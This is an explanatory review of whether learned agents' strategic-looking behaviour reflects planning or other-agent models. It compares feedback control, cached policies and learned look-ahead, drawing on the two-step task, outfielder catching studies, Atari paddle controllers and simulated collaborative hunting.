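# Does strategic-looking behaviour in learned agents require planning or models of other agents?

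## What can produce behaviour that looks strategic, and what tells the causes apart

Strategic behaviour, in the everyday sense, takes account of what will happen later and what others are likely to do. People show it when they negotiate, play chess or hold back a price cut for fear of a price war. A learned agent is a program, sometimes controlling a robot, whose choices come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some learned agents now do things that look similar, such as hunting in teams, keeping prices high, sharing kitchen work and sacrificing chess pieces. People who watch them often describe them as planning or as working out what other agents are thinking.

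Several quite different processes can lead to the same strategic-looking move, and some of them involve neither prediction nor any notion of another mind. Describing the move as strategic may still be right, but the move alone doesn't establish it. Psychologists have faced this difficulty with animals and people for about a century, and many of the tests for learned agents come from their work.

Whether an agent works out future consequences at the moment it acts is a separate question from whether it represents other agents as more than moving objects, though observers tend to conflate the two. A robot could compute the path of an approaching rival several seconds ahead, just as it would for a rolling ball, without representing the rival as having goals. Another robot could have an accurate record of which rivals are timid and still act purely from habit.

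### Four ways to block a doorway

A robot might be guarding a room with one doorway when a rival robot approaches from across the hall. If the guard moves into the doorway just in time and the rival turns away, an onlooker would think the guard had foreseen the attempt to enter and prevented it.

The cause may be **feedback control**, which means acting to shrink the gap between a sensed quantity and a target value, without predicting what comes later. A thermostat works this way. The guard might sense its distance from the straight line between the rival and the doorway, and move to reduce that distance to zero. That distance is the **controlled variable**, the quantity that a feedback controller keeps at or near its target. As the rival approaches the doorway, the line gets shorter, so a guard that stays on it ends up in the doorway.

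Feedback control can produce more complex behaviour than a thermostat's. Migacev, Mengers and colleagues (2026, *No Plan, Yet Human*) applied a controller from robotics to the Tower of London, a clinical test of planning in which people rearrange coloured beads on three pegs in as few moves as possible. At each step the controller picks the move that most steeply reduces the mismatch between the current and target boards, without searching ahead. The researchers ranked 24 problems by how many surplus moves the controller needed, and compared the ranking with results from 155 healthy people and 140 patients with Parkinson's disease, mild cognitive impairment or stroke. The controller's ranking fitted the patients' results better than a search program's did, most clearly in Parkinson's disease, but the search program fitted the healthy people's results at least as well.

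This evidence against planning is weaker than it looks. The search program used breadth-first search, which explores every option level by level, and Migacev and colleagues cite earlier work in which such searches described people poorly and planners with adjustable depth described them best. The controller also has the rules for legal moves built in. Even so, a system with no look-ahead can work through a test that clinicians use to measure planning, and it has trouble with many of the same problems as the patients.

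A **cached policy** is a learned mapping from situations to actions that the agent applies without working out consequences at the time of acting. Over thousands of practice rounds, the situation "rival three metres off and heading this way" became tied to the action "move to the door", because that action paid. The guard now does it much as a commuter follows the usual road even though it is under construction, an example of habit from *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*

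*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines **planning** by three requirements: the agent must form possible future courses of action, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and these plans must influence what it does. The definition does not specify where the agent's ability to plan came from.

An **explicit planner** is a search procedure that the designers built into the agent to run on a model of the environment. The guard would have a simulator of the hall and a routine for trying out moves in it. Using these, it would find that the rival gets through in four steps if the guard stays put, but that the guard arrives first if it goes left now. The game-playing program MuZero runs this kind of search on a model that it learns from experience.

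**Learned look-ahead** is planning-like computation that a network develops through training, without a built-in planner. In this case, the designers only rewarded successful blocks and gave the guard no simulator. Training produced a network that internally represents what the guard and the rival could do next, and uses those representations to choose the guard's action.

### What the guard may know about its rival

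A **model of another agent** is an internal state that tracks the other agent's traits, next action or beliefs and affects the choices of the agent that has it. Registering the rival's position does not count, because the guard also registers the positions of the walls. Such models can be divided into three grades.

- **Traits** are lasting features such as speed or boldness. A guard that tracks them can wander off a little when the rival is slow and stay close to the door when it is fast.
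- The **next action** is what the rival is about to do. The guard might read a coming right turn from the angle of the rival's wheels and know nothing about its character.
- **Beliefs** are what the rival currently takes to be true. Following them, or **belief tracking**, is more than predicting the next action.

Suppose the room also has a side door, and someone bolts it while the rival can't see. The rival will still try that door. A guard that tracks the rival's beliefs expects this and can take its time at the front, whereas a guard that knows only the state of the room expects the rival at the front straight away. A simple rule such as "rivals go back to the door they used last" might make the same prediction as belief tracking, so a fair test needs situations where the two predict different doors.

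Any of these grades can occur with any of the mechanisms. For example, a cached policy can respond to "bold rival" as part of the situation, while an explicit planner can use a simulator in which the rival always rolls straight ahead.

### How agents learn from reward

Many of the agents in question are trained with **reinforcement learning**, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is called the agent's policy.

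A model-based agent has a component that predicts how the environment will change, and in the standard picture, as in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), it uses that component to simulate the consequences of different actions when it has to decide. A **model-free agent** learns from reward with no component designed to make such predictions. The most influential model-free method, by the account in *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022), is Q-learning. Its update rule, in the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), fits on one line:

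Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step, the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′. It then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the sum of r and its highest estimate for any action in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

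Suppose the guard starts with every estimate at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A successful block takes two moves. The guard sets off while the rival is still far away, which earns no reward, and then steps into the doorway, which earns a reward of 1. After the first success, stepping into the doorway is valued at 0.5 and setting off is still valued at 0. On the second success, the value of setting off rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although no reward has ever followed that move directly. With enough repetition, the value of stepping into the doorway approaches 1, the value of setting off approaches 0.9, and the guard sets off early every time. The guard chooses its moves by looking up these values and never predicts where the rival will be, although an onlooker would see foresight.

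Some agents combine this rule with a model. In Dyna-Q, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent also learns to predict what follows each action, and between real steps it applies the same update to imagined ones, so planning has no separate update rule (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this use of imagined steps background planning and contrasts it with decision-time planning, where the agent consults its model to choose its next move. The definition of planning above covers only the decision-time kind. A guard that trained overnight against a simulated rival and applies the stored result in the morning is therefore acting from a cached policy, even though it used predictions to build that policy.

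"Model-free" therefore describes what the designers built into an agent, not what a large network learns to compute during training. Theorists have tried to prove that some agents must contain a **world model**, whatever their designers intended. A world model is information from which one can predict the effects of the agent's actions.

### Tests and what each mechanism predicts

The block at the doorway looks the same in every case, so to tell the causes apart an experimenter has to change something, either outside the agent or inside it. There are two main tools for working inside the agent.

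A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. To find out whether the guard's network contains information about which way the rival will turn, the experimenter records this list at thousands of moments, notes which way the rival then turned, and trains the classifier to predict the turn from the numbers. If it predicts well on new cases, the information is there. But the classifier might be computing the turn itself instead of reading it from the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping their probes very small and training comparison probes on the raw picture of the scene, then counting only how much better the main probes did than the comparison probes.

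A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information. Testing this requires an **intervention**, which means changing the network's internal activity, its inputs or its partner to see whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. If the experimenter overwrites the pattern for "rival will turn right" with the pattern for "left", a guard that relies on this pattern should move left even though it can see the rival going right.

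| Test | Feedback control | Cached policy | Learned look-ahead | Explicit planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturb the supposed controlled variable (shove the guard off its line) | Prompt correction that cancels the shove, whether or not it matters for the block | Correction where training covered similar situations | Correction where the shove threatens the block | Correction where the model predicts that the shove threatens the block |
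| Change the goal or layout (open a second doorway) | Same behaviour, until someone resets the target | Old behaviour persists until new training | Sensible new behaviour at once, if training was varied enough | Sensible new behaviour at once, if the model and goal include the change |
| Replace the other agent | No change, as long as the sensed quantity responds as before | Errors with rivals that move unlike those in training | Depends on how well its predictions fit the newcomer | Depends on the rival in its simulator |
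| Give extra computing time before the move | No gain | Little or no gain | Gain in hard situations, up to a limit | Gain, until errors in the model dominate |
| Read and alter internal states | Probe finds the present gap; altering it shifts the movement | Probe may find later moves; altering those readings leaves the present choice alone | Probe finds later moves; altering them redirects behaviour toward the altered plan | The plan is open to inspection in the search itself; altering the model changes the choice |

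The top row is the core of a procedure from perceptual control theory, a school of psychology that treats behaviour as the control of what an organism senses. Replacing the other agent mostly helps answer the second question, what the guard knows about its rival. Experimenters often do this by **stranger pairing**, which means testing a trained agent with a partner or rival it never met in training. They use a **frozen policy**, with further learning switched off, because an agent that keeps learning may retrain itself to fit the newcomer. Success with strangers is ambiguous because a guard that assesses each rival will cope with new ones, but so will a guard that ignores who the rival is.

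Extra computing time has a similar weakness. Bush and colleagues studied a type of model-free network that already did better with more time to compute, but they treated this as only a partial answer, since something other than planning might explain the gain. Probes can mislead too. An agent with fixed habits behaves predictably, so a probe may be able to read its later moves from its present activity even if those moves play no part in its choice. That is why the last row requires altering that activity as well as reading it.

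Changing the goal is the oldest way to tell the causes apart. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes an outcome devaluation experiment in which an animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers pellets of a different flavour. The experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and returns the animal to the levers, which now deliver nothing. An animal that predicts which pellet each lever brings will prefer the lever for the flavour that wasn't paired with illness, while one that relies on stored values will press both equally, because its past experience of the two levers is the same.

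*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for artificial agents. A small grid world has two exits, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from nearly everywhere. The experimenters then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and retrained the agent only from starting points right beside that exit, where a one-way passage kept it from seeing the rest of the grid. When returned to the middle of the grid, an agent that planned fully over a learned model turned to the other exit at once. Q-learning needed more training there, and its lost performance was equivalent to about 39,500 training steps of complete failure.

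Failure on this test is harder to interpret. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known agents with learned models, on an improved version. Both adapted poorly, as MuZero had in the earlier study. The paper then compared three simple agents in a grid world, all with models and all equally good at the original task. Only the agent that kept refreshing its value estimates for positions all over the map switched exits. Another refreshed only the estimate for its current position, so the change never spread beyond the exit. An agent can therefore have a model and still act out of habit. Success is not conclusive either, because much of the switching agent's flexibility came from background planning.

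### The two-step task, and a habit that passes for a plan

A single behavioural test can also make a habit look like a plan. The best-studied example is the two-step task from neuroscience. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed it in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to tell planning from habit in people's choices without having to spoil a reward.

In a common version, the player first chooses between two spaceships. Ship 1 usually flies to planet X and ship 2 to planet Y, but on 30 per cent of trials the chosen ship goes to the other planet. On arrival the player makes a second choice, which may or may not be rewarded. The chances of reward drift over time, so the player does better by continuing to learn.

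Trials with a rare flight help distinguish a simple habit learner from a planner. Suppose the player takes ship 1, lands on Y by chance, and gets a reward. A habit learner raises its value for ship 1, the action that came before the reward, and tends to take ship 1 again. A planner raises its value for planet Y, then calculates each ship's value by weighting the value of each planet by the chance of reaching it. If X is now worth 0.4 and Y 0.6, ship 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and ship 2 is worth 0.54, so the planner switches. Over many trials, the habit learner's tendency to repeat its choice of ship should depend on reward alone, while the planner's should depend on the combination of reward and flight type, since a reward makes it stay after a common flight and switch after a rare one. Daw and colleagues found both influences in human choices.

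Akam and colleagues simulated a range of learners on the task and found two ways this signature can be misleading. In the original design, a well-tuned planner won on 55.7 per cent of trials, compared with 55.8 per cent for the habit learner and 50 per cent for guessing, so an animal has little reason to plan. They therefore studied a simplified version in which the usual flight happens 80 per cent of the time and each planet offers a single option. One planet gives a reward with a probability of 80 per cent and the other with a probability of 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap after each block of 50 trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the habit learner on 59.4 per cent.

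In this version, even the plain habit learner showed the pattern expected of a planner. When it strongly prefers one ship, that ship is usually the right one, and the right ship produces more rewarded common flights and more unrewarded rare ones. Those two kinds of trial therefore tend to come from periods when the learner would have chosen the same ship again anyway. Controlling for whether each choice was correct removes this misleading pattern.

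The other problem survives that correction. A habit learner need not describe its situation as the experimenter does. Akam and colleagues gave one learner a richer description, in which the choice between ships counts as four different situations according to where the last trial ended and whether it paid. Ordinary model-free learning then arrives at a fixed table:

| How the last trial ended | Ship to take next |
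|---|---|
| Reward on X | Ship 1 |
| Reward on Y | Ship 2 |
| No reward on X | Ship 2 |
| No reward on Y | Ship 1 |

After a rare flight of ship 1 to Y and a reward there, the table selects ship 2, the same switch a planner would make. The learner does not predict where a ship will go. It responds to a stimulus that happens to be a good clue to which planet is giving rewards. Earlier trials distinguish the two, because the learner's choice depends only on the latest trial, whereas a planner's depends on several, with older trials counting less.

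A more refined imitator closes that gap. After each trial, it uses the laws of probability to update its estimate of which planet is currently the rich one, and it has a fixed response to each answer. It won about as often as the planner, and its choices looked almost the same in every summary that the researchers computed. They could separate the two only by fitting complete models of each strategy to the choices from ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a human volunteer does about 200 trials. Whether this imitator counts as model-free is debatable. It never predicts which state will follow an action, so it does not plan in the sense defined above, but Akam and colleagues grant that its estimate of the rich planet is a form of world model, and they prefer to speak of a spectrum.

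Akam and colleagues doubt that human volunteers rely on strategies that only look like planning, because the volunteers get instructions about the task and only a short session. They are more concerned about animals that train for a very long time. Artificial agents are closer to those animals in how much training they get. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports that a network with memory produced the planner's pattern of choices perfectly after a model-free method had trained it on many rounds of a two-step task. The researchers suspected that the network did this by using a richer description of its situation, a possibility for which they cited Akam and colleagues.

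*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) drew a bolder conclusion from the same kind of evidence. It ran the language model GPT-3 through the two-step task, 20 rounds at a time, and concluded from its choices that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to taking human-level performance as a sign of human-like computation, which they call the ascription fallacy. Their main target is Centaur, a language model that its makers trained further on more than ten million human decisions and put forward as a step toward a unified theory of cognition. On the two-step task, language models without that training, given only a description of the task, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. This weakens the claim that Centaur's fit to human choices reveals a mechanism it shares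 with people, though it does not establish how any of these models chooses.

Akam and colleagues suggest making imitation much harder by occasionally swapping which ship usually flies to which planet. A reward on Y then no longer indicates which ship to take. A planner that keeps track of the flights adjusts easily, while the table of four responses stops working and the refined imitator needs a far more complicated set of situations. Where behaviour alone is not enough to tell the causes apart, they also suggest using recordings of neural activity. In an artificial network, an experimenter can record every unit and overwrite any of them.

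## Catching a ball and playing Pong by keeping one quantity steady

An outfielder can catch a high fly ball without knowing where it will land. Fielders many metres from the landing point start running early in the flight and arrive as the ball comes down, so it looks as though they have calculated where it will land. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they do, because the catch doesn't require it.

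### The fielder's rule

Chapman's rule, published in 1968, concerns the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. The tangent of this elevation angle is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) derives how this tangent changes for a ball that flies without air drag.

Let the ball leave the bat at eye height with horizontal speed v and return to eye height after T seconds. Its height after t seconds is (g·t/2)·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone standing at the landing point is at a horizontal distance of v·(T − t) from the ball at that moment. Dividing height by distance cancels the factor T − t:

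tan(elevation) = g·t / (2·v)

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate when seen from the landing point. If g is 9.8 m/s² and the ball leaves the bat with a horizontal speed of 10 m/s and an upward speed of 15 m/s, it stays up for 3.06 seconds and lands 30.6 metres away.

| Where the fielder stands | Tangent after 1 s | Tangent after 2 s | Growth | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.49 | 0.98 | Steady | None |
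| 5 m too deep | 0.39 | 0.67 | Slows down | Run in |
| 5 m too close to the bat | 0.65 | 1.85 | Speeds up | Run back |

Running also changes the tangent, so the fielder can adjust speed until the tangent grows at a steady rate. A fielder who starts 5 metres too deep and jogs in at 1.63 m/s from the moment of the hit sees the tangent grow by a steady 0.42 per second, and covers the 5 metres in the 3.06 seconds before the ball arrives.

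Steady growth in the tangent has to end in a catch. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its distance, and if it has grown steadily, it approaches a positive number as the height goes to zero, so the distance must go to zero too. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the flight, so it also covers balls slowed by drag or wind, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to keep the growth steady.

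The fielder tries to keep the acceleration of the tangent of the ball's elevation angle at zero. This strategy, called optical acceleration cancellation, requires no estimate of g, v or T. For balls hit to one side, the fielder needs a second rule, such as running so that the compass direction to the ball stays constant.

### The test for the controlled variable

A rule could work without being the one fielders use. Perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, includes a procedure for finding out whether they use it.

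The procedure relies on feedback, which can cancel a disturbance without measuring it, as Moore notes in *PCT and Beyond* (2016). If each unit of error produces G units of correction, a steady push that would have moved the quantity by d moves it by only d/(1 + G). With G at 19, a push that would have moved it 20 centimetres moves it 1 centimetre. If G is too high, the loop overshoots and may start to oscillate.

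The test looks for this resistance to disturbance. A car's cruise control makes a simple example:

1. Guess which quantity the system controls, such as the car's speed.
2. Find a disturbance that would change this quantity if nothing opposed it. With the throttle fixed, a certain hill would slow the car from 100 to 70 km/h.
3. Apply the disturbance and measure the quantity. If the car slows to 70, the guess is wrong. If it slows only to 98 while the throttle opens wide, speed remains a candidate and throttle position does not.
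4. Check that the system does the correcting and that it depends on sensing the quantity. With the speed sensor disconnected, the hill should slow the car.
5. Look for other quantities that normally change together with the candidate, and choose a disturbance that separates them. With larger tyres, the same wheel rotation carries the car faster. If the road speed now settles above 100 while the wheels turn at their old rate, the controlled variable was wheel rotation all along.

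Ball catching shows why the last step matters. Richard Marken, one of the theory's main advocates, built a model fielder that controls the speed at which the ball appears to move. Wilson (2016) notes in *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* that the ball then traces a straight line across the model's field of view, although the model does not control straightness. An observer who measured only the line could easily mistake its straightness for the controlled variable.

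Wilson, a psychologist from a rival school, accepts that behaviour is closed-loop control but objects that the theory has no account of what information is available to an organism in a given task, so its users can fit a model around the wrong variable. He cites Marken's model of people moving both hands in rhythm. People who move their hands in opposition tend to switch to moving them symmetrically as they speed up, and Marken acknowledged that his model did not capture this. In the comments below the review, Marken replied that the theory's equations severely constrain its models and that the search for controlled variables guides discovery. Wilson's objection identifies a limit of the test, which can only choose among variables that somebody has thought to try.

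### Bending the flight of virtual balls

Fielders could catch ordinary fly balls either by predicting the landing point or by running so as to cancel the ball's optical acceleration, and both strategies produce similar running paths. In a third theory, linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move along a straight line, which also produces a similar path. Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight to distinguish between the three theories.

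The study, run at Brown University, tested eight baseball and four softball players from varsity teams (Brown University, 2010). Each wore a head-mounted display and ran freely in a room 40 feet square while the system recorded the positions of head and glove. Some of the virtual balls began on a normal path and then moved in a way no real ball could. A fielder who had predicted the landing point from the first part of the flight would keep heading for the wrong place after the change, while one who was cancelling optical acceleration would respond to the new motion as it appeared. The players' movements matched optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with the other two theories.

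Some very high pop-ups in real baseball provide a similar disturbance. The ball's spin produces a sideways force stronger than air drag, and its path has a cusp or a loop near the top. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) argues that these paths mislead fielders who use the optical strategies that usually work, which would explain why even professionals waver as they run to such balls. The wavering is weaker evidence than the laboratory result, because a fielder who predicted the ball's flight but ignored its spin would also go wrong.

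Fink and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence against the idea that fielders settle on a landing point early and run to it, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising their prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner built a model of a fielder who keeps revising. The model uses the ball's apparent size and motion, its known physical size and the strength of gravity to repeatedly estimate how long the ball will stay up and where it will land. The simulated fielder then moves at the speed needed to get there in time. They report that under normal gravity its paths are almost indistinguishable from those produced by optical acceleration cancellation, so they think Fink and colleagues could not have detected this strategy.

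They therefore ran a virtual-reality experiment with gravity at its normal strength or 10 per cent weaker or stronger. They kept data from eleven people, who moved to intercept a football that landed 3 metres from their starting point after about 3.5 seconds. When the ball landed in front of them, people took more curved paths under stronger gravity. The predictive model reproduced this, while a controller using only optical quantities produced less curved paths, and giving it extra adjustable settings did not help. People also overestimated the remaining flight time under stronger gravity, as they would if they partly assumed normal gravity.

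This is good evidence that knowledge of gravity can influence interception, but the task favoured prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and participants had to press a button when they thought it had returned to eye height, so they had to judge that moment without seeing the ball. They also had only a few metres to cover, whereas an outfielder may have to sprint. Moreover, the most successful model predicts but does not plan by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it estimates a single landing point and heads there without comparing alternative courses of action.

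Even when optical acceleration cancellation guides how fielders run, it may not determine whether they run. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether the strategy also explains how fielders judge that a ball is catchable, and concluded that it does not.

### A controller that plays Pong and Breakout

Two Atari games, Pong and Breakout, are standard tests of interception for learning programs. In Pong, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In both games, a good player always seems to have the paddle where the ball is about to arrive.

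Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games Using the Same Perceptual Control*, wrote a controller by hand for both games, with no training at all. An ordinary image-processing routine locates the ball and paddle in each frame. The controller then works in four levels, and the error at each level sets the target for the one below:

- The top level controls the distance between paddle and ball, with a target of zero.
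- The second controls the direction in which the paddle moves.
- The third controls the paddle's position.
- The bottom level controls the button presses that move it.

The researchers set the correction strength to 1 at every level and did not tune it. The controller does not calculate where the ball will be later. The best scores they list for the controller and for other players are below. In Pong, the score is the winning margin, so 21 is a perfect game.

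| Player | Training frames | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built controller | 0 | 862 | 18 |
| DQN, a model-free network trained by Q-learning | 10 million | 401 | 21 |
| Rainbow, a later model-free network | 200 million | 120 | 21 |
| DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game | 200 million | 312 | 21 |
| SimPLe, which also learns a model | 4 million | 16.4 | 5.2 |
| Human record | – | 864 | 21 |
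| Random play | – | 2 | −20 |

The controller's 862 was its best score in 500 games. Gulrez and Mansell put its average at somewhat over 400, close to DQN's. In Pong, it won by 5 or 6 points on average with frame skipping, in which the program acts only once every few frames. Without frame skipping, it won every game 21–0. The smaller margin with frame skipping is consistent with the controller's reliance on the latest reading, since it does worse when that reading is out of date.

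The controller struggled in Breakout when only one or two bricks were left, because the ball could get stuck in a repeating path that never reached them. The researchers added random noise to the controller to break the pattern, but this usually made it lose a life. Clearing the last bricks requires aiming the ball, and the controller has no variable that refers to the bricks.

Even so, the results show that a high score in either game doesn't require planning. A game can run for thousands of frames, but each return is a separate, short problem that the agent can solve using only the current gap between paddle and ball. The ball also doesn't dodge, unlike the prey of a hunting team. Success in a long game is therefore no evidence that an agent looks many steps ahead.

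The scores don't show how the trained networks play. Gulrez and Mansell suggest that their results raise the question of whether perceptual control explains human skill better than reinforcement learning does, but similar scores can't answer it. The designers also built into their controller much of what the networks had to learn, above all to watch the ball and paddle and keep the distance between them at zero. DQN may have learned the same rule, a cached policy that sends the paddle to a different spot for each kind of approach, or some way of anticipating bounces.

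An experimenter could apply the test for the controlled variable by shifting a trained network's paddle a few pixels while the ball is moving away. A network that controls paddle–ball distance would correct the shift immediately, even though the shift makes no difference to the next return. A network that moves the paddle only as needed to return the ball could leave it in place until the ball came back. A paddle that stayed put would rule out simple tracking, but an immediate correction wouldn't prove that the network computes nothing else.

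### When reacting is best, and when predicting is

Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that reacting and predicting, which the dispute over fielders treats as rival methods, can both be solutions to the same problem. Their simulated catcher has an internal model of the ball's flight, but the flight is partly random and the catcher sees the ball imprecisely, especially away from the centre of its gaze. At each step the program computes the sequence of movements that minimises a total combining the expected miss distance, uncertainty about the ball and the effort of running. It carries out the first movement, observes the ball again and recomputes the whole sequence.

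By the definitions used for learned agents, this catcher is an explicit planner. Belousov and colleagues had it start about 6 metres from the landing spot of a ball that flew 15 metres in 3 seconds, copying an earlier experiment with people. The planner ran in a curve, and the tangent of the ball's elevation angle grew at a steady rate. Its movements also fitted three other rules from the literature, including linear optical trajectory, about as precisely as human catchers' had. The program's cost function contains none of these rules.

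The rules stopped working when the ball went over the catcher's head and running backwards was too slow. The planner then had the catcher turn away from the ball, run forwards at full speed towards the predicted landing point, and turn round near the end to watch again. People sometimes do this too, as in the 1954 World Series, when Willie Mays turned his back on a long drive, ran to the fence and caught the ball over his shoulder. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* cites researchers who took such catches as evidence that fielders predict the landing place, run there and wait. But according to Brown University's account, the catch is famous because fielders rarely turn their backs on the ball.

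Belousov and colleagues tested what decides between the strategies by giving the catcher about 14 metres to cover in 3 seconds and varying two quantities. The first was the randomness of the ball's flight relative to the blur in the catcher's view. When the flight is very random, predictions soon become unreliable, so new observations are more useful. The second was the catcher's reaction time as a fraction of the flight time. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek had already pointed out in *Catching fly balls* (2009) that earlier tests of Chapman's rule ignored this delay. For an outfielder, the delay is about 0.2 seconds of a 3-second flight, which hardly matters, but the catcher behind home plate often has only a fraction of a second in total.

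| Reaction time relative to flight | Ball's flight | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Predictable | Turns towards the ball as soon as it can, then watches it to the end |
| Long | Predictable | Runs to the predicted point without checking |
| Short | Very random | Switches repeatedly between running and looking; only reacts, if it can reach the ball without turning away |
| Long | Very random | Misses |

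Reaction and prediction can therefore produce the same behaviour. An outfielder who follows Chapman's rule may be doing what an ideal planner would do under the same conditions. Observers can't rule out planning because the tangent grows steadily, any more than they can infer planning from a well-timed catch.

The two are still different mechanisms. Belousov and colleagues derive which movements are best, but they do not claim that a person's brain solves their equations during a three-second flight. A fielder could learn the reactive part of the solution through practice and use it without a model of the ball, although theorists have tried to prove that a good enough regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The clearest behavioural evidence of prediction comes from moments when the fielder cannot see the ball. A fielder who still runs to the right place has no current reading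 to correct, and so must be relying on an expectation of where the ball is going.

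## Simulated predators that divide the hunt between them

Prey, unlike a ball, changes course to get away, and a lone predator that only tries to close the gap may never catch a faster animal. Some predators, such as lions and chimpanzees, split the work, with some hunters chasing while others block the escape route. Biologists call this collaborative hunting when the hunters take different, complementary roles, and they have reported it in only a handful of vertebrate species. Many biologists took it as a sign of a large brain and of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as intentions and beliefs to others. eLife's *What does it take to hunt together?* describes a milder version of this view, in which hunters need only represent and anticipate their teammates' actions.

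Field reports from animals with smaller brains have cast doubt on both versions. Observers have described coordinated hunting in Harris' hawks, in crocodilians, and in groupers that hunt alongside giant moray eels in the Red Sea. A 2018 study of the yellow saddle goatfish concluded that the fish hunt together by following simple decision rules. But field observers can see only what animals do, not how they decide. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues therefore built simulated predators whose learning method they knew exactly, and described them in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (2024).

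### The simulated hunt

The hunt takes place in an empty square whose sides are 20 times as long as an agent is wide. One prey tries to survive for 30 seconds, and all the agents choose a new action every tenth of a second. The researchers varied three things:

- There were one, two or three predators.
- The predators accelerated at 120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's rate.
- A catch earned a reward of 1, either for every predator or only for the one that made the catch.

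A lone predator has nobody to share with, so there were 15 conditions rather than 18. Predators and prey also lost 1 point for leaving the square, and the prey lost 1 point when a predator touched it.

Each agent had its own small network, which learned over a million hunts by an extended version of DQN, the model-free method from the Atari comparison. The network received the current positions and velocities of all the agents and estimated the value of accelerating in each of 12 directions and of doing nothing. It had no memory of earlier moments and no model of the environment to plan with. The agents learned independently, so the learning method treated a predator's partners as part of the environment, like the edges of the square.

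### When chasers and blockers appeared

Even alone, predators at least as fast as the prey succeeded in 99 per cent of hunts, so partners could add little. The researchers therefore concentrated on predators slower than the prey. These rarely succeeded alone, and each added partner raised the success rate.

More hunters would catch more prey even if they ignored one another, so Tsutsui and colleagues compared the teams with a prediction for independent hunters. If a lone hunter succeeds with probability H₁, the chance that at least one of n independent hunters succeeds is

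Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

If a lone hunter succeeded 10 per cent of the time, two hunters acting independently would succeed 19 per cent of the time and three would succeed 27 per cent. The slow teams did much better than independent hunters would be expected to in every condition except the one with two predators and individual rewards.

The predators' paths suggest why. In one example with individual rewards, both predators ran at the prey in much the same way and hadn't caught it after 30 seconds. With shared rewards and the same starting positions, one predator chased the prey while the other took a different route, and they caught it in 3 seconds.

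To measure this across many hunts, the researchers divided the square into 1,600 cells and counted how often each agent was in each cell. They then correlated each predator's counts with the prey's. A chaser goes where the prey goes, so its correlation should be high, while a blocker's should be near zero.

| Slow predators | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | – |
| Two | 0.83 and 0.78 | 0.65 and 0.01 |
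| Three | 0.41, 0.56 and 0.45 | 0.17, 0.54 and 0.03 |

The pair with shared rewards had a clear chaser and blocker. These roles were mostly stable, but Tsutsui and colleagues found signs in the distances travelled that the two predators sometimes swapped them.

Three predators succeeded about equally often whether or not they shared the reward. Even when rewarded individually, they sometimes cut off the prey's escape by using the edges of the square and one another's chases. One of eLife's reviewers doubted that this should be called "cooperation" when the reward isn't shared, and the researchers agreed that it was a more limited form, comparable to that of the groupers and morays, which don't share their catch. So a hunter can block an escape route without having a common goal with its partners or a theory of their minds.

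A hunt also counted as a success if the prey left the square, although the predators received no reward for that in training. The averages are over ten random seeds, which were ten sets of starting positions and apparently not ten separate training runs. The small error bars therefore don't measure how reliably training produces a blocker.

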